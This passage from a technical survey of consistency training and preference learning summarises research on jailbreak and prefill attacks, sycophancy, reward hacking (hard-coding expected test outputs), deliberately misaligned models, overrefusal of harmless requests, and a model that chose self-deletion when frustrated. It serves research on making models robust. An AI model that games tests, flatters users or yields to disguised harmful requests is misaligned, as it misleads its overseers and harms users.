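In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as a request to argue for a policy and a request to argue against it. One of Anthropic's own models judged whether the two responses were equally thorough and willing. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer flagship models, so these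 figures may not describe current assistants. An assistant that refused both requests in every pair would count as perfectly even-handed, so Anthropic measured refusals separately.

Paired tests conflict with group-specific training. In a swapped-name test, an answer that changes with the user's group is a fault, but the method of Brodkey and colleagues works by changing answers according to group. A developer who wants to use both has to decide for which requests the answers can depend on taste, and apply the paired test to the rest.

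### Unknown groups and who chooses them

Every worst-group method depends on a list of groups. Ramesh and colleagues used countries, which are easy to record. Chakraborty and colleagues inferred the groups from the verdicts, but a person still chose the number of groups. Inferred groups can also be inaccurate. Gopinadh and colleagues' clusters scored only 0.44 for agreement with the true groups, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance, even though the simulated raters followed simple rules. Real raters may differ in ways that no recorded attribute captures.

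The list of groups matters because a worst-group objective ignores group size. Suppose 10% of users want answer B, which gives instructions for hurting someone. The same objective that gives a neglected minority its fair share would then produce those instructions half the time. Maximizing average reward gives this group almost nothing, but it does the same to every other group of that size. A developer can exclude some preferences before training, for instance with a separate limit on harm, but then the people who write the exclusions decide which minorities count.

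Conditional value at risk is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses, and it can be computed without a list of groups. Any group that makes up at least that fraction of examples has an average loss no higher than this figure, so reducing it lowers the limit on every such group's average loss, including groups nobody thought of. The drawback is that the worst examples may have high losses for reasons unrelated to any group. With $\alpha=10\%$, if 2% of the verdicts are recording errors and they have the highest losses, a fifth of the training effort goes into fitting errors.

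## Training for the same answer when a prompt is reworded or slanted

A single user can also get two different answers from an assistant by rewording a question or adding an opinion to it. The general relational term penalises the difference and allows training to change both answers. But when one prompt is clean and the other adds a hint or disguises the request, developers usually have more reason to trust the answer to the clean prompt. The three best-known methods of consistency training therefore keep that answer fixed and train the model to give it for the slanted prompt too.

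### Three ways to carry over the clean answer

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, use training questions like this one: which gas do human cells use to release energy from food? The options are (A) carbon dioxide, (B) nitrogen, (C) hydrogen and (D) oxygen. In the slanted version, the user suggests A, just before the list of options. Suppose a model answers with a single letter, with these probabilities:

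| Answer | Clean prompt | Slanted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A (the user's hint) | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| D (correct) | 0.95 | 0.38 |

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, in 2024. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean prompt, most likely with D.
2. The trainer attaches that answer to the slanted prompt.
3. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer given the slanted prompt.

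The loss on D starts at 0.97 and would fall to 0.05 if the model became as sure of D with the hint as it is without it. BCT does not require anyone to know that D is correct. If the model had answered B on the clean prompt, BCT would have trained it to answer B despite the hint, so the method removes the hint's effect but does not correct the model's other errors.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, proposed a second method, activation consistency training or ACT, which works on the model's internal state. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers updates a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. ACT trains the activations on the slanted prompt $\tilde x$ to match those of the original model on the clean prompt $x$:

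$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\;\big\|h_{\theta}^{t,l}(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0}^{t,l}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $h^{t,l}$ is the list for token $t$ at layer $l$, and $\theta_0$ are the parameters before training. The average covers only the longest ending that both prompts share, which in the example is the list of options and everything after it. When Irpan and colleagues included all the tokens, training became unstable. ACT never uses a response, so it contains no information about which option to choose.

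The researchers first checked whether matching activations would help. While a small model, Gemma 2 2B, processed slanted questions, they overwrote its activations with those from the clean versions. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in only one layer raised the rate to 65%.

Han and colleagues' method, on-policy consistency training or OPCT, lets the model answer the slanted prompt itself and has a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, grade the answer. The teacher sees only the clean prompt. For each token $y_t$ the model writes, the trainer computes

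$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and makes tokens with a high $\delta_t$ less likely. In the example, answering A gives $\ln(0.60/0.03)=3.0$, a large penalty, while D gives $\ln(0.38/0.95)=-0.92$, which counts as a reward. The average over the model's own answers is 1.45, and it is zero only when the two columns of the table match. This is the same formula as the KL penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reference model reads a different prompt.

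BCT and OPCT differ in which responses the model learns from. BCT trains the model on responses that are good from start to finish, so the model gets no practice in what to do after it starts reasoning that the user seems confident about A. OPCT grades passages of that kind. Han and colleagues give an example in which a model trained with fixed targets works out which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, then picks a different option because the prompt attributes it to "a leading expert".

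All three methods pass the separability test. Because the original model is frozen, its behaviour on the clean prompt is fixed, and the trainer can compute the loss on each slanted prompt without the current model's output on any other prompt. Pairing the clean and slanted prompts affects the loss only by determining the target.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

Irpan and colleagues tested BCT and ACT on four open models and on Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode turned off. They trained the models separately to resist wrong hints and to resist jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play, to get past a model's refusals. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but fulfilled when they were disguised.

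They also tried direct preference optimisation, with the clean answer as the chosen response and the slanted answer as the rejected one. In addition, they tried supervised fine-tuning on fixed targets from older models, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for the hints and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the jailbreaks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two columns show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, in two test sets.

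| Training | Avoids the wrong hint | MMLU | Jailbreaks that succeed (ClearHarm) | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildguardTest) | Harmless answered (XSTest) | Harmless answered (WildJailbreak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Older models' answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
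| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

The gain on wrong hints was modest because Gemini already avoided most of them. Open models had more room to improve. BCT raised the share of wrong hints avoided from 62% to 74% on Gemma 3 4B and from 68% to 80% on Gemma 3 27B, with little change in MMLU scores. ACT did about as well.

BCT was far stronger than ACT against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. Irpan and colleagues attribute part of this to how they chose among training runs, and they trained without the harmless requests that developers normally mix in. The two harmless test sets are small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

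The results in the second row seem to depend on whether the targets come from a model about as capable as the one in training, rather than on whether the targets are fixed. On the hints, training on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers lowered Gemini's MMLU score by 24 points. On the jailbreaks, however, training on answers from the much closer Gemini 2.0 Flash removed most successful attacks and preserved more helpfulness than BCT did. BCT's own targets are also fixed once the model has written them. Irpan and colleagues see another advantage in fresh targets. When a developer changes its rules for how the model should respond, the model's clean answers already follow the new rules, while an old dataset still reflects the previous ones.

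ACT and BCT appear to change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Training Gemini with both at once protected it against jailbreaks no better than BCT alone.

### On-policy training against fixed targets

Han and colleagues compared OPCT with BCT, which fine-tunes a model on clean answers that the original model wrote in advance. They trained three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions with wrong hints. The models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT.

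Those rates include cases where the model would have made the same mistake without a hint. Subtracting the rate at which the model picks the same wrong answer on the clean prompt isolates the effect of the hint, which was 1 to 3 percentage points after OPCT. OPCT reduced this effect by 76% to 85%, and BCT reduced it by 36% to 72%. Most of the remaining 8.1% is therefore ordinary error, which consistency training doesn't address.

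Both methods stopped nearly all jailbreaks from a fixed collection. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against each defended model. It succeeded on about 97% of held-out harmful requests against undefended models and on almost none after OPCT. Their figures for BCT conflict. The detailed results give attack success rates of about 12% and 4% on two Qwen models and close to zero on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, but the abstract implies an average of 13% and the introduction gives 87%. The detailed figures still favour OPCT, though the margin matters mainly on the smaller Qwen model.

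The methods differed more in how much capability they preserved. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b fell to single-digit scores on tests of science, mathematics and instruction following, while OPCT preserved much of its ability. After training on hints, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with fixed targets and at most about 7 with OPCT.

Sampling from the model during training is a plausible reason, since OPCT adjusts responses the model already gives instead of imposing new text. But the training settings also differed. In the jailbreak runs, BCT used a learning rate ten times as high as OPCT's and repeated the same 100 harmful prompts five to nine times, always with a refusal as the target. Those settings could damage a model even if fixed targets do no harm in themselves. Irpan and colleagues tried several learning rates for each method and saw no comparable collapse with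 BCT.

OPCT also takes longer to train, because the model has to generate new responses throughout training. For the hints, OPCT training took about 48 hours in total, compared with 2.5 hours for the fixed-target runs. Han and colleagues did not compare OPCT with preference training or with reinforcement learning on safety rewards.

### New targets and new threats

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced two more targets for a trainer to match within the network: the pattern of attention, meaning how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, and the values inside the layers' feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. They then applied these methods, along with BCT and ACT, to several new problems in which other kinds of text serve as the slant.

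In a prefill attack, an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an agreement to help, and the model continues from there. BCT reduced the success of these attacks to zero. The two new methods barely helped because a model processes text from left to right, so the start of the reply can't affect its activations on the prompt. Those activations are already identical with and without the attack, so training has nothing to correct.

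BCT also worked best on a problem that builds up over a conversation. After a user repeatedly rejects its answers, Gemma 3 27B begins to write text that resembles distress, and it sometimes chooses to delete itself when given the option. BCT eliminated this behaviour, while all three methods that match internal states made it slightly worse.

BCT trained only on jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, but BCT trained on the conversations with repeated rejection made the model worse at refusing jailbreaks. Gautam and colleagues suggest that staying calm and continuing to engage is right with a frustrating user but wrong with a dangerous request. A term that rewards "the same answer as before" still teaches the model particular answers, and these can generalise in ways the consistency requirement doesn't specify.

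### Agreement between languages

Translation rewords a prompt, but neither version is obviously the clean one. A model may name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked in English and Sydney when asked in Swahili. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, compare two routes to an answer. The direct route is to answer the question in English. The round trip is to translate the question into Swahili, answer it in Swahili, and translate the answer back into English. The model is consistent if both routes give the same distribution of answers, apart from how sharply it concentrates on the most likely ones.

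Their objective rewards answers that are likely on the round trip and penalises drift from the reference model. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the reference model's distributions in the two languages, with answers translated so that they can be compared. The best distributions are

$$\pi_1^*\propto q_1\,q_2^{\,s_1},\qquad \pi_2^*\propto q_2\,q_1^{\,s_2}$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ set how strongly each language follows the other. If $s_1s_2=1$, then $\pi_1^*$ is proportional to $(\pi_2^*)^{s_1}$, so both languages rank the answers in the same order. Since this solution is known in advance, Liu and colleagues skip reinforcement learning and train the model's log-probabilities directly towards it, using translated questions and answers without labels.

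Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Swahili, with Sydney taking the rest.

| Strengths | Canberra, English | Canberra, Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 40% |
| English as anchor ($s_1=0.1$, $s_2=10$) | 79% | almost 100% |
| Equal ($s_1=s_2=1$) | 73% | 73% |
| Swahili as anchor ($s_1=10$, $s_2=0.1$) | 6% | 43% |

With Swahili as the anchor, the model gives the same wrong city across languages. The results for English and Swahili show the same pattern. Anchoring on English raised Swahili accuracy by 4.2 points without lowering English accuracy. English accuracy fell by 4.8 points with equal strengths and by 11.7 points with Swahili as the anchor.

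Across nine models and 26 languages, Liu and colleagues report that consistency improved, while accuracy stayed stable in English and rose in other languages. The table shows results on a multilingual version of MMLU. The consistency score measures how similarly the model ranks answers in different languages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama 3.1-8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 60.9 | 72.2 |
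| Consistency objective, no labels | +10.6 | +9.4 | +5.3 |
| Preference optimisation, with labels | +12.3 | +10.1 | +1.3 |
| Preference optimisation, then consistency | +13.1 | +13.8 | +3.1 |

On two of these three models, per-example preference optimisation improved consistency slightly more than the objective designed to improve it, but preference optimisation needed labels, which are scarce in some languages. On Llama, training for consistency after preference optimisation added another 3.7 points, so preference optimisation had not removed all the inconsistency.

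### Reward models that change their scores

Reward models can also be inconsistent, and a language model trained on their scores may exploit this. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model prefers the better response in each pair. It applies 28 kinds of change that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra spaces around punctuation.

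Leading reward models often changed their scores and reversed their preferences when their inputs were altered, and some alterations made them less accurate than chance. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, correct solutions always put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones always put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%, so it had evidently been relying partly on the box. Even when the ranking stayed the same, the scores could shift considerably, which matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

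Their remedy adds a penalty on score differences. For a response $y$ with human score $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde y$, the reward model $r$ minimises

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with $\alpha=10$. They compared this with simply copying the human score to the paraphrase, which gives a per-example loss of $(r(x,y)-s)^2+(r(x,\tilde y)-s)^2$. If the human score is 3, a reward model that gives the two versions 2 and 4 has a copying loss of 2, and so does one that gives both versions 2. With the penalty, the first has a loss of 41 and the second a loss of 1. Only the penalty distinguishes errors that conflict from errors that agree.

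| Category | Original: standard | Copied scores | Penalty | Altered: standard | Copied scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 67.5% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 69.1% |

The first three columns of figures give accuracy on the original pairs, and the last three give accuracy on the altered pairs. On altered pairs, the penalty gave higher accuracy than copied scores in all four categories and higher accuracy than standard training in three. It was trained only on paraphrases but generalised well beyond them. On original pairs, it lowered accuracy in every category.

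Wu and colleagues mainly measure robustness by how much accuracy falls from original to altered pairs, so a method can appear more robust because it does worse on the originals. In the safety category, the fall shrank from 9.2 to 5.8 points even though accuracy on altered pairs went down.

The penalty also improved the language model's responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, and in another experiment fine-tuned a language model on responses chosen this way. Responses obtained with the reward model trained with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. The judge was Llama 3 70B, the language model that had also written the paraphrases. Because the penalty was compared with standard training, these results don't show how much of the improvement copied scores would have achieved.

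### When consistency training makes a fault more stable

Consistency training on a slanted prompt assumes that the clean behaviour is good. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it isn't. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 deliberately faulty models:

- **Reward hacking:** the model games a test, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs of a program.
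- **Emergent misalignment:** training on risky financial advice leads to harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- **Spurious correlation:** the model rates a restaurant review as positive if it mentions ambiance.
- **Sycophancy:** the model confirms a user's wrong answer about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

The sycophantic models learned from only about 20 examples. In every example, the user's answer was right and the model confirmed it, but the models learned to confirm wrong answers as well.

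Africa and Mani then applied seven methods, two of which were versions of ACT and BCT. In the other five, the model wrote new training answers for itself. Depending on the method, it kept the most confident of three attempts, kept the attempt that a separate ranking model scored highest, kept an answer that stayed the same when the format changed, revised its first draft, or attached its own grade to the answer. They report 602 runs, although the runs in their tables add up to 682. The table gives average changes in percentage points for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The last column is a control, in which the model trained on its most likely answer to each prompt with no selection or revision.

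| Fault | Rate before | Five labelling methods | ACT | BCT | Plain self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 18% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | +1.2 |
| Sycophancy | 78% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Results varied so much between runs that Africa and Mani rely mainly on how often each fault decreased. Across all seven methods, reward hacking decreased in 63% of runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, spurious correlation in 50% and sycophancy in 25%. With ACT, sycophancy decreased in 2 of 20 runs, far fewer than expected by chance. With BCT, it decreased in 7 of 20, which is consistent with no effect. A run with no change counts as a failure to improve.

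Their theory concerns methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ rises with the score, selection makes misaligned answers more common, and more candidates make it worse. If $\eta$ falls, selection helps. Suppose 60% of answers in the top half of scores are misaligned and 40% in the bottom half, so the overall rate is 50%. The best of three answers comes from the top half with probability $1-0.5^3=0.875$, and is therefore misaligned with probability

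$$0.875\times0.6+0.125\times0.4=0.575$$

In practice $\eta$ was nearly flat, usually varying by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores, so selection should have had little effect. On one model with reward hacking, selection did matter less than expected, since keeping the only answer generated worked about as well as choosing among up to 16. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the effect comes simply from training on answers the model wrote itself, whose distribution differs from its usual output. Mixing in answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction in reward hacking, so the source of the answers also mattered.

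The plain self-training control supports this for reward hacking and emergent misalignment, where it did about as well as most of the labelling methods. For sycophancy, Africa and Mani infer from the control's slightly negative average that scoring and selection cause the increase, but this inference is weaker. Sycophancy decreased in only 30% of the control runs, close to the 25% for the consistency methods. In matched comparisons, only one of the five labelling methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control.

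The increase also depended heavily on the model. The five labelling methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and lowered it by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that training on human feedback protects against the effect. If the five models in the average had equal numbers of runs, nearly all of the average increase came from the base Llama model, since the other four models averaged an increase of less than half a point.

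Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses unstable behaviour and reinforces stable behaviour, which would explain why reward hacking decreased and sycophancy didn't. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while attempts at reward hacking varied widely. The answers of a small and a large model diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. But in the 70-billion-parameter models, the labelling methods increased reward hacking in all ten runs, by 23 points on average. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may cheat more coherently. If so, the hypothesis could still hold, but a developer couldn't tell from the type of fault alone whether training will reduce or increase it.

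#### Why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite

Irpan and colleagues started with normal models, whose answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy. Africa and Mani point out that their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too, and training reproduced that sycophancy.

This explanation fits the labelling methods, which can train on a sycophantic answer directly, but it fits ACT and BCT less well. In Africa and Mani's example training pair, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the slanted prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. The clean prompt contains no user opinion for the model to agree with.

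Damage to the models may partly explain the large changes in both directions. After ACT and BCT, the faulty models averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After the labelling methods, they averaged about 52%, although a breakdown of the same runs by model gives about 33%, so at least one of these tables is wrong. A model that can no longer do arithmetic can't correct a user's arithmetic, and one that can no longer follow a task can't game it. Gemini, by contrast, lost only one to three points on MMLU when Irpan and colleagues trained it to resist hints.

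The two groups also implemented the methods differently. Irpan and colleagues trained the model to match, on the slanted prompt, the original model's behaviour on the clean prompt. Africa and Mani recomputed the clean target from the current model at every step, and their BCT matched token probabilities instead of a sampled answer. The loss on the slanted prompt therefore depends on the model's current output for the clean one, which makes this version a true relational term, but nothing in it keeps the clean behaviour from changing.

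The experiment is therefore better evidence that consistency training copies whatever the clean prompt elicits than it is of how large the effects are. A developer has to check the responses to the clean prompts before training on them. Irpan and colleagues did so by keeping only the requests that their model refused. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for safety again afterwards. On a test of compliance with harmful requests, where lower is safer, their models' average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, even when the targeted fault had decreased.

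### Details that should change the answer

The opposite failure is excess invariance, in which a model learns to ignore a detail that matters. One of Han and colleagues' prompts asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old. The recipe would be a good answer for an adult, but whole cherry tomatoes are a choking hazard for a child that young. A developer who generated training pairs by adding personal details to clean prompts, and told the model to ignore them, would be training it to give the recipe.

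Africa and Mani's prompt pairs for emergent misalignment come close to this. The clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the slanted one adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for potentially higher returns. A model trained on reckless advice is safer if it ignores the addition. But a good adviser would consider the client's attitude to risk, while still warning against gambling with an emergency fund.

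Even a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, the model is 95% sure of D, and a user who is right 80% of the time on such questions says A. The odds in favour of D fall from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so the model should still answer D, but with 83% confidence. If it had been undecided, it should have moved to 80% confidence in A. Training on the clean answer removes both adjustments. The wrong-hint tests can't detect this problem because every hint in them is wrong, and a model could even improve its score by rejecting whatever the user suggests.

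Gautam and colleagues found a clear case of excess invariance. They trained a model to resist adopting a persona when a conversation gradually supplies biographical facts about someone. Matching the values inside the feed-forward blocks stopped the model from adopting the persona, but the model also stopped engaging usefully with biographical information about harmless people. BCT prevented the persona without this loss. Gemini's refusals of harmless requests after jailbreak training may have a similar cause, since a model that sees role-play only around harmful requests can learn to associate role-play itself with harm.

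One remedy is to train on pairs whose scores should differ as well as pairs whose scores should match. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this for reward models. A language model identifies the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites a response to make one of them better or worse. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version. The pairs that should tie are made by attaching two responses to an unrelated question. Neither response is relevant to that question, so differences in length or style should not affect the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, and the reward model was more robust on reWordBench.

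Han and colleagues use the contrast between prompts to make a model more sensitive to details. The teacher's prompt includes a safety fact, for example that children under 24 months should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes. The prompt for the model in training contains only the question, so the model has to learn to mention the danger unprompted. On safety facts from subjects absent from training, OPCT did better than fixed targets on two of three models and equally well on the third. But Llama 3.1-8B also became more cautious about harmless questions on the same subjects, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

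The relational objective can require a different recipe when the child's age changes, the same recipe when only the wording changes, and equal effort on mirrored political requests. Tests also need both pairs whose answers should differ and pairs whose answers should match, since a model that ignored every personal detail would score perfectly on a test with only irrelevant changes.

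## Preference models and cyclic preferences

A reward model learns from separate pairs of responses, but it gives each response a single score. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. The model's preferences are therefore transitive without developers adding a constraint, even if the raters' combined preferences are not.

Suppose three raters compare three answers to a prompt. One ranks them A-B-C, another B-C-A and the third C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority goes in a circle, which is called a Condorcet cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one answer beats another is the difference between their scores, and around a cycle these differences cancel:

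$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0$$

In the example, each of the three log-odds is $\ln 2$, so they add up to 2.08. The best-fitting scores are equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair, although the true rate is 67%. More comparisons of the same kind don't correct this error.

Transitivity resembles the population-level terms of earlier sections in that no single comparison can violate it. But the loss is still a sum over pairs and has no term for transitivity, so a developer can't relax the constraint by changing a weight. The constraint comes from the form of the model, which assigns each response a single number. Direct preference optimisation has the same limitation, because the reward it implies is also one number per response.

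The form also rules out some preferences that contain no cycle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds multiply to 9 to 1, so A has to beat C 90% of the time.

### What the scores recover

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that true scores exist. Comparisons identify only the probability that one response beats another, for each pair that raters compared. Scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly if the chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources, such as a strong model and a weak one. The score of a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second.

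When no set of scores fits, training finds the one whose predictions have the smallest average KL divergence from the true probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The result therefore depends on which pairs a developer collects. If raters in the example compare A with B ten times as often as either of the other pairs, the fit predicts that A beats B 64% of the time, which is nearly right. But it also predicts that B beats C only 43% of the time and that C beats A only 43% of the time, so it picks the wrong winner for both pairs.

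If every pair of responses is equally common, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the other responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for comparisons that depend on something the data don't record, such as who the rater was. In the three-rater example, every answer has a Borda count of one half.

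The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, so its count is 70%, and the reward model puts B first. This is arguably reasonable, since 40% of raters rank A last and none rank B last. But the ranking of A and B then depends on whether C was in the data. Raters also have a reason to lie, because if A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 40% and A wins.

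Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a preference model's scores rank responses by average utility if the unrecorded differences act like the same random noise on every response. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from comparisons alone.

They tested the effect on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, without giving the reward model that label. On jailbreak prompts, a reward model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response higher 52.4% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, and one trained on both did so 25.1% of the time. Their remedy is to predict a range of scores for each response and judge it by the low end of that range. This penalizes responses on which the two criteria disagree, because their ranges are wide. The better of two versions reduced the rate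 to 13.4%, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

### Reading the scores as probabilities

A Bradley-Terry fit can also mislead a developer who reads its output as the probability of an event. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a language model that predicts the results of a robot's actions.

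In a simple example, a robot pushes a cube that ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle. A judge sees where the cube went and says which of two descriptions is closer to the actual position. "Left" beats "right" half the time. "Middle" also beats "left" half the time, because it is closer whenever the cube goes right, and the same holds for "middle" against "right". Since every comparison is even, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives each outcome a probability of one third, including the middle, which never occurs. This happens even though the judge is always truthful, because a description can win comparisons by being closer than the alternative without ever being correct.

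In the experiment, a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an object it should not touch. Shi and colleagues divided the results into 12 possible events. For each layout and push, they ran all 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave the exact probability of each event. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on these probabilities. On new layouts, its estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by 2.4 percentage points on average. They then continued training with comparisons from a truthful judge.

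With 64 comparisons per condition, the model's probability for events that never occurred rose from 0.8 points to 39.0 in one run and 43.1 in another. With 16 comparisons it was already 33.1. More feedback would not have removed the error, because the optimum of the objective, which Shi and colleagues had calculated before training, puts 37.9 points on such events. When they trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, the figure stayed below 1 point. This shows that the objective caused the error, although a developer usually doesn't know the rule human raters use.

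The event the model rated most likely was still correct about as often as before. The harm to decisions depended on where the misplaced probability fell. Some fell on physically impossible events that counted as hazards, and with the old safety threshold the robot wrongly refused 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold removed the loss but required knowing the true probabilities. After the researchers excluded the impossible events, the model still put about 29 points more probability on events that never occurred than the model trained with the judge's rule, but its decisions were on average less than 1 point worse.

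The study covers one small model, one task and one judge, and it omitted the reference model that direct preference optimisation normally uses. With an accurate reference model, the evenly split comparisons in the left-right example would leave the probabilities unchanged. But a reference model can introduce another error. If the cube goes left 80% of the time and "left" wins 80% of its comparisons with "right", direct preference optimisation with $\beta=1$ multiplies the correct odds of 4 to 1 by 4, so the model predicts "left" 94% of the time.

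### Whether a comparison raises the preferred answer

Because the loss depends only on the gap between two scores, training on a comparison can widen the gap while lowering both scores. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation and recorded the scores before and after each step. The chosen response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

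The cause is the spillover between examples that share parameters. For a small gradient step on one comparison, with $s_y$ the score of the preferred response and $s_z$ that of the other, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta s_y\propto\|\nabla s_y\|^2-\nabla s_y\cdot\nabla s_z,\qquad \Delta(s_y-s_z)\propto\|\nabla s_y-\nabla s_z\|^2$$

The second expression is never negative, but the first can be. If the two gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(2,1)$, the preferred response loses 1 unit and the other loses 3. The gap grows by 2, but both responses can lose probability to responses that nobody compared.

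Bareilles and colleagues prove more generally that adding a comparison with a very small weight never narrows the gap between its two responses at the trained optimum, provided that the loss is smooth and always falls as the gap widens. This covers direct preference optimisation but not identity preference optimisation, which pulls the gap towards 1 and so narrows any larger gap. Preference training can therefore guarantee that the preferred answer improves relative to its rival, but not that it becomes more likely. If a developer needs it to become more likely, the objective must also score that answer on its own.

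### Models that can represent a cycle

The simplest way to allow cycles is to train a network that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Such a network can give different verdicts when someone swaps the two responses, and ranking $K$ responses takes a number of comparisons that grows with $K^2$. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) avoids both problems by giving each response a short vector of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per response, $v_i=(a_i,b_i)$, the log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

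$$s(i\succ j)=a_ib_j-b_ia_j$$

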